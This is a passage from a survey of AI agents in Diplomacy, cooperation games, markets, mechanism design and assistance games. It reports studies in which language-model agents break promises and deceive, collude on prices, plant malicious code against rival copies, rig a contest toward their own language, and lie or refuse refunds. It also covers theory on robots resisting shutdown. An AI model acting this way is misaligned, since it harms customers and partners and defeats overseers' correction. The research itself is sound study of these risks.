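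The players had the opposite impression. They took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were bad at detecting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to one another as lies, and the recipients spotted five. Cicero probably broke its word less often than the people it played. This supports the "largely" in Meta's claim, but not team member Mike Lewis's statement, quoted by Park and colleagues, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

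### Talk or tactics

Wongkamjan and colleagues also wanted to know whether Cicero wins by negotiating or by moving its units well. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. The average number of supply centres at the end is better evidence of its strength. Cicero had more than the human players with each of the seven powers, and as Austria it had 7.9 to their 1.0.

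Negotiation seems to have contributed little to Cicero's strong play. When Cicero tried to get people to change their planned moves, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, while people succeeded with one another 21.1% of the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. Sending messages about actual moves gained a copy 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages from old games, and the 95% interval (−0.5 to 0.9) includes zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Copies of the same program can presumably predict each other fairly well without talking, so this test may understate the value of talking to people. Jonathan May, a co-author, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and knows what moves to make.

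Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for eight tactics in games between people and found that all eight correlated with gaining centres over the year. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and they may exist partly because players who are doing well have more to discuss.

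General-purpose language models can now play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model. The score adds up years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, came last with 29.4. Changing the prompt to push the small model Devstral to attack instead of holding its position raised its wins as France from three in ten games to nine.

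Duffy and colleagues used another language model to check whether four of the models kept their promises. On average, the share of promises each model broke ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. Some of the broken promises may also not have been deceptive. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, but language models also get support orders wrong more often than other orders.

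Those models date from 2025, and there are much stronger ones now. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested somewhat newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all tried deception without prompting, by signalling intentions they did not mean to follow.

### The cooperative AI programme

Cicero's developers wanted it to cooperate as a means of winning, whereas research on cooperative AI makes cooperation itself the goal. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which lists four things that agents need to cooperate. They must understand what others want and will do, communicate with them, make commitments that others can rely on, and have institutions, such as shared rules, that support all of this. Cicero can do the first two to some extent. Diplomacy is designed without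 binding commitments, but *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* added them to a version of the game by letting programs agree on contracts for their moves.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together, like two cars that have learned to drive on different sides of the road. In conflict, agents have different aims and reach an outcome that is worse for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In collusion, agents cooperate at the expense of others, for example by keeping prices high.

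In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Vincent Conitzer argues that agents who serve their users well can still end up with bad outcomes. He imagines two agents that each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The lower number determines the overall quality, and both agents receive it as a payoff. The agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of 22, which the two split if they chose the same quality.

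If both choose 100, each gets 100 + 11 = 111. An agent that drops to 90 loses 10 in quality but gains 11 in bonus, for a total of 112. The other agent then does better by dropping too, and the same calculation applies at every level. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 11. The agents' goals are nearly the same, and each agent may represent its user perfectly, but both users lose about nine tenths of what they could have received.

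Conitzer's title refers to a possible remedy that relies on programs doing things people can't, such as reading each other's code. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) considered a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

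However, this fails if the two programs' code differs by even one character. Caspar Oesterheld (2018) proposed a more robust program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other until one of the simulations cooperates by chance, after which all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε against it, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half.

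### Testing mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism that should make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. It tested six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma above and a game similar to Conitzer's, and instructed each model to maximize its own points.

Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. If a player's partner will stop cooperating for good after a single defection, the player can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points from always cooperating. Defecting earns 3 points immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 0.8/0.2 = 7. Under reputation, players get a new partner each round and can see that partner's record.

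Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a third party that follows a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than deciding for oneself. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points, each player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. In the experiment, the language models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

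Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with the records of past partners too** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own record** | 0.32 | not calculated |
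| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediation helped most. Reputation did worst, and giving the models more information about past partners made it worse still. In theory, each kind of mechanism can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too, and theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Each combination of models and game ran only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Contracts need someone to enforce them and a payoff that players can transfer, which many real situations lack.

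*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite problem. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the target is met. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p), so meeting the target is better for the group only when p is above one half.

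Four of the five models contributed roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing was a loss. Several could work out which choice earned more at a given risk, but this hardly affected their contributions. When their five partners were scripts that never contributed, which put the target out of reach, no model consistently made the sensible choice to keep its units.

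The prompts probably explain much of the contrast with *CoopEval*. Huynh and colleagues' basic prompt did not give the players a goal, told them that the group "must" reach the target, and hinted at an equal split. When they used neutral wording and added that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. A group of identical models that reaches the target may therefore just be contributing by default, and testers need to vary the incentives and the partners to find out.

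Selection did not reliably favour cooperation in this game either. Within a group, whoever contributes less earns more, whether or not the group succeeds. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, meeting the target mattered more, and at moderate and high risk selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

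## Designing the rules: auctions, mechanisms and incentives for AI agents

The contracts in *CoopEval* made cooperation worthwhile by changing the payoff for each action, in games where everyone knew the payoffs. But often the designer of the rules doesn't know what the players want and has to ask them, and the players may gain by lying. Much of mechanism design deals with this problem. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the players' actions or reports into an outcome and, often, payments. Its designer chooses a goal, works out which relevant facts are private, chooses the rules and payments, and checks whether anyone would gain by misreporting.

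The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a program that schedules a meeting. The goal is to choose the day with the highest total value to the three people attending, and only they know their own values.

| Value of meeting on | To Alice | To Bob | To Cory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Tuesday** | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| **Wednesday** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

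Suppose the program asks for everyone's values and picks the day with the highest total. If all three are honest, it picks Tuesday. But if Alice reports 2 for Tuesday instead of 8, Tuesday's total drops to 13 and the program picks Wednesday, which she prefers. This rule is not incentive compatible, because players can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

### Making honesty pay

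Payments can remove agents' incentive to misreport their preferences. The simplest case is a second-price auction for a single item, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10, 8 and 5 to three bidders, and each bids that amount. The first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2. Any other bid above 8 would give the same result, and any bid below 8 would lose the item. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8.

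The same reasoning works for any set of bids. Let v be what the item is worth to a bidder and h the highest rival bid. A winning bidder gains v − h, whatever they bid, so they want to win when v is greater than h and lose when v is smaller. Bidding v achieves both, even if the bidder doesn't know h. Bidding truthfully is therefore a dominant strategy. If winners paid their own bids, the first bidder would want to bid just over 8 and would have to guess the others' bids.

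Under the revelation principle, a designer who wants players to have dominant strategies needs to consider only truthful mechanisms. If each player's dominant strategy in some mechanism involves lying, the designer can add a program that asks the players for their true preferences and then plays that strategy for them. They have no reason to lie to the program, since it already plays their best strategy. The principle doesn't guarantee that a good mechanism exists. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, without payments or limits on what players may prefer, any mechanism with dominant strategies and at least three possible outcomes lets a single player dictate the result.

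With payments, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is truthful for any number of outcomes. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each player the amount by which their participation reduces the others' total value. Without Alice, Bob and Cory would meet on Monday, which is worth 14 to them. Her participation changes the day to Tuesday, which is worth 11 to them, so she pays 3 and is left with 8 − 3 = 5. If she lies to get Wednesday, which is worth only 6 to the other two, she pays 8 and is left with 10 − 8 = 2.

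### How bidders can cheat together

VCG can also sell several items at once. Suppose bidder 1 offers 10 for items A and B together, bidder 2 offers 7 for A, and bidder 3 offers 6 for B. Bidders 2 and 3 win because their offers total 13, which is more than 10. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would win both items, and the other bidders would get a total value of 10. With bidder 2 present, they get only bidder 3's value of 6. Bidder 2 therefore pays 10 − 6 = 4, and by the same calculation bidder 3 pays 10 − 7 = 3.

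Now suppose that bidders 2 and 3 both bid 10. They still win, but each pays 10 − 10 = 0, and the seller gets nothing for items that bidder 1 would have paid 10 for. This is consistent with the proof that honesty is dominant, because each bidder gains only from the other's lie. If only bidder 2 exaggerates, its own payment stays at 4, while bidder 3's falls from 3 to zero. They don't need a binding agreement, because neither can do better by going back to the truth.

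A single buyer could do the same by bidding under two names. This is a particular worry with software agents, which are easy to copy.

### Collusion among AI agents

Language models collude readily in simulated markets. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs set prices, each trying to maximize its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on price floors.

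Without the channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging the same price. What matters is how far the price stays above cost.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities instead of prices. In the two-player version, each player earns 15 − X per unit, where X is the total quantity. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by raising its own quantity to 5.625.

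Both agents began with a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once the first had lowered its quantity again.

Yao and colleagues call this cooperation. Their formula can describe two buyers who value each unit at 15 and pay a price that rises with the total quantity. It equally describes two sellers with no costs, whose price falls as they sell more. If each seller cuts its sales from 5 to 3.75, the price rises from 5 to 7.50 and customers get a quarter less, so the sellers' cooperation is collusion against their customers.

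The prompts strongly affected these results. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. In a related game, the prompt for cooperative play recommended signalling a willingness to cooperate and punishing anyone who took advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence that language models can sustain collusion than that they will start it unprompted. In larger groups, the agents failed to cooperate when they could see only the total of everyone's choices. A designer might discourage collusion by publishing only totals, but customers can't compare sellers without seeing individual prices.

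### When agents know too much

More information can also make a market worse when nobody is colluding. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in double auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits a bid and each seller an asking price, all at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. The pairs trade in that order, each at the midpoint of its two prices, until the auction reaches a pair whose bid is below its asking price.

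Under coarse disclosure, the agents knew the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the maximum gain from trade they achieved.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
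| **Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With full disclosure, sellers on every model raised their markups over cost, and buyers on nearly every model offered less. Suppose an item costs a seller 20 and is worth 80 to a buyer. If both know this, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may offer 30, and they lose a trade worth 60. The midpoint rule encourages this, because a seller who asks for 10 more gets 5 more if the trade still goes through. In a second-price auction, by contrast, the winner's bid doesn't affect the price.

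Full disclosure sometimes helped. When pairs of agents bartered two kinds of goods, it reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good exchanges are harder to find, it helped nine of the ten models. A designer therefore needs to test a disclosure rule with the models that will use the market, and test it again when those models change.

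The agents in all of these markets have exact, fixed payoffs and clear instructions, while real customers may be unsure what they want or change their minds. Most of the experiments also use copies of one model. Anthropic found that such copies behave very similarly (18 of 30 agents in one experiment chose the same name for a software branch) and expects agents in real use to vary more, which could make collusion harder. However, Erdogan and colleagues found that full disclosure also lowered gains in auctions between different models.

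Evidence from real trade is more limited. In Anthropic's Project Deal in December 2025, about seventy employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. This shows that agents can trade for people, but not how well a market would work if the agents tried to exploit it.

### The case for designed markets

Agents can also do badly because nobody has set any rules. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A price per request would have given each agent a reason to hold back.

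Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and unaware of the others. The copies soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and planting malicious code. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or did not end. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the conflict with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Even rules that agents agree on may therefore benefit whoever proposed them.

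Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that people should design markets for agents before they emerge by accident. They point to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest giving agents their own currency to partly insulate the rest of the economy. Agents could also use this currency to settle conflicts between their users. If two people want the same holiday apartment, for example, one person's agent could give way in return for a payment to spend on something its user cares about more.

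To make this fair, each user would get the same budget, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is an allocation in which nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the agents equal, since more capable ones may bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection. The experiments on collusion suggest that agents could also defeat the auction by coordinating their bids, even if every user started with the same amount.

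### Designing what the machine wants

Classical mechanism design takes the players' preferences as given. A government can tax a polluter but can't decide what the polluter wants. AI developers have more control, because training shapes what a system pursues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts machines with the employees economists study, who have their own desires. It argues that a machine's aims differ from its owner's only because nobody can write down exactly what the owner wants.

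The effects of training can be unpredictable. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, and that Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to training on business tasks, and it disappeared in a later model trained without either.

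Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game for cases where the objective is hard to write down. The person and the robot share a payoff that only the person knows. Russell and Norvig's textbook includes a small example from this work, in which a person named Harriet values each paperclip at t and each staple at 1 − t. The robot initially considers every t between 0 and 1 equally likely. Harriet makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

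| Harriet makes | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| **Two paperclips** | 90 paperclips | 92t |
| **One of each** | 50 of each | 51 |
| **Two staples** | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |

Given these replies, Harriet should make two paperclips when 92t is greater than 51, that is, when t is above about 0.554. She should make two staples when t is below about 0.446, and one of each in between. The robot's replies also make sense given her strategy. If it sees two paperclips, it can infer that t lies between about 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.78. Making 90 paperclips is then worth about 70, compared with 50 for an even mix. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

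If Harriet were working alone, she would make two paperclips whenever t was above 0.5. At t = 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04, while one of each is worth 1. But if she made two paperclips, the robot would respond by making 90 more, and the total would be worth 47.8 instead of the 51 they get if she makes one of each. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.04 to show the robot that she has no strong preference.

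The robot pays attention to Harriet because it is uncertain about t, not because a rule requires it to. Without any information, the best it can do is make 50 of each, for a value of 50. If it responds to what she makes, its own output is worth about 68 on average. A robot that was certain that t was 0.9 would make 90 paperclips whatever she did. The same reasoning can apply to an order to shut down. If a machine is unsure what its owner wants, the order is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so the machine has a reason to obey.

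### When the machine starts with the wrong beliefs

This reason disappears if the robot's assumptions are wrong. A robot whose prior rules out any t below 0.6 will produce 90 paperclips even if Harriet makes only staples.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a more serious case. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error prefers the risky action for both values of θ, and nothing the person says can change that preference. The error therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which outweighs the most the person can gain in all the others.

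An ordinary shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers make the robot obey shutdown instructions automatically, the person can achieve an expected value of 0.9, though a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid receiving them. Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the system being right, since its purpose is to work when other safeguards have failed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that no single reward can meet all five of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction, and proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety above the task.

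Even a moderately wrong prior can be a problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the shape the person wants, but one of two correct moves for the other shape. A robot that assumes the person is ignoring it will therefore consider the move twice as likely under the right shape. If the robot gave the right shape a probability of 0.25 beforehand, the move raises this to only 0.4, and the robot builds the wrong one. The person's other move also leads to the wrong shape. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the person can't correct it in time.

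Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the other shape would have chosen the move that clearly pointed to it, so a person who places a block at the side must want the first shape. This works when each goal has a move that can identify it.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that if some human values can't be weighed against one another, then the payoff function the machine is trying to learn does not exist, and being uncertain about it doesn't help.

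### Scaling up assistance games

Assistance games are also hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and the AI agent together get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The paper also proves that, under a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do.

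*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gave up such guarantees to handle a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the person's plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped, probably because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to act from the same noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

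The AI also needs a simulated person to practise with during training. Programs that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best simulated person overall used piKL, the method behind Cicero's planning, and was based on recordings of five people building houses.

Working with this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built 3% and saved only four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing other incorrect blocks itself after someone removed one or two misplaced ones.

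The experiment doesn't address the objections about wrong priors or conflicting values. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was roughly right, and every house had an exact plan that determined which blocks were correct. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as moves and a second model judging whether the user's task was done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear, but what counted as success would depend on the judge.
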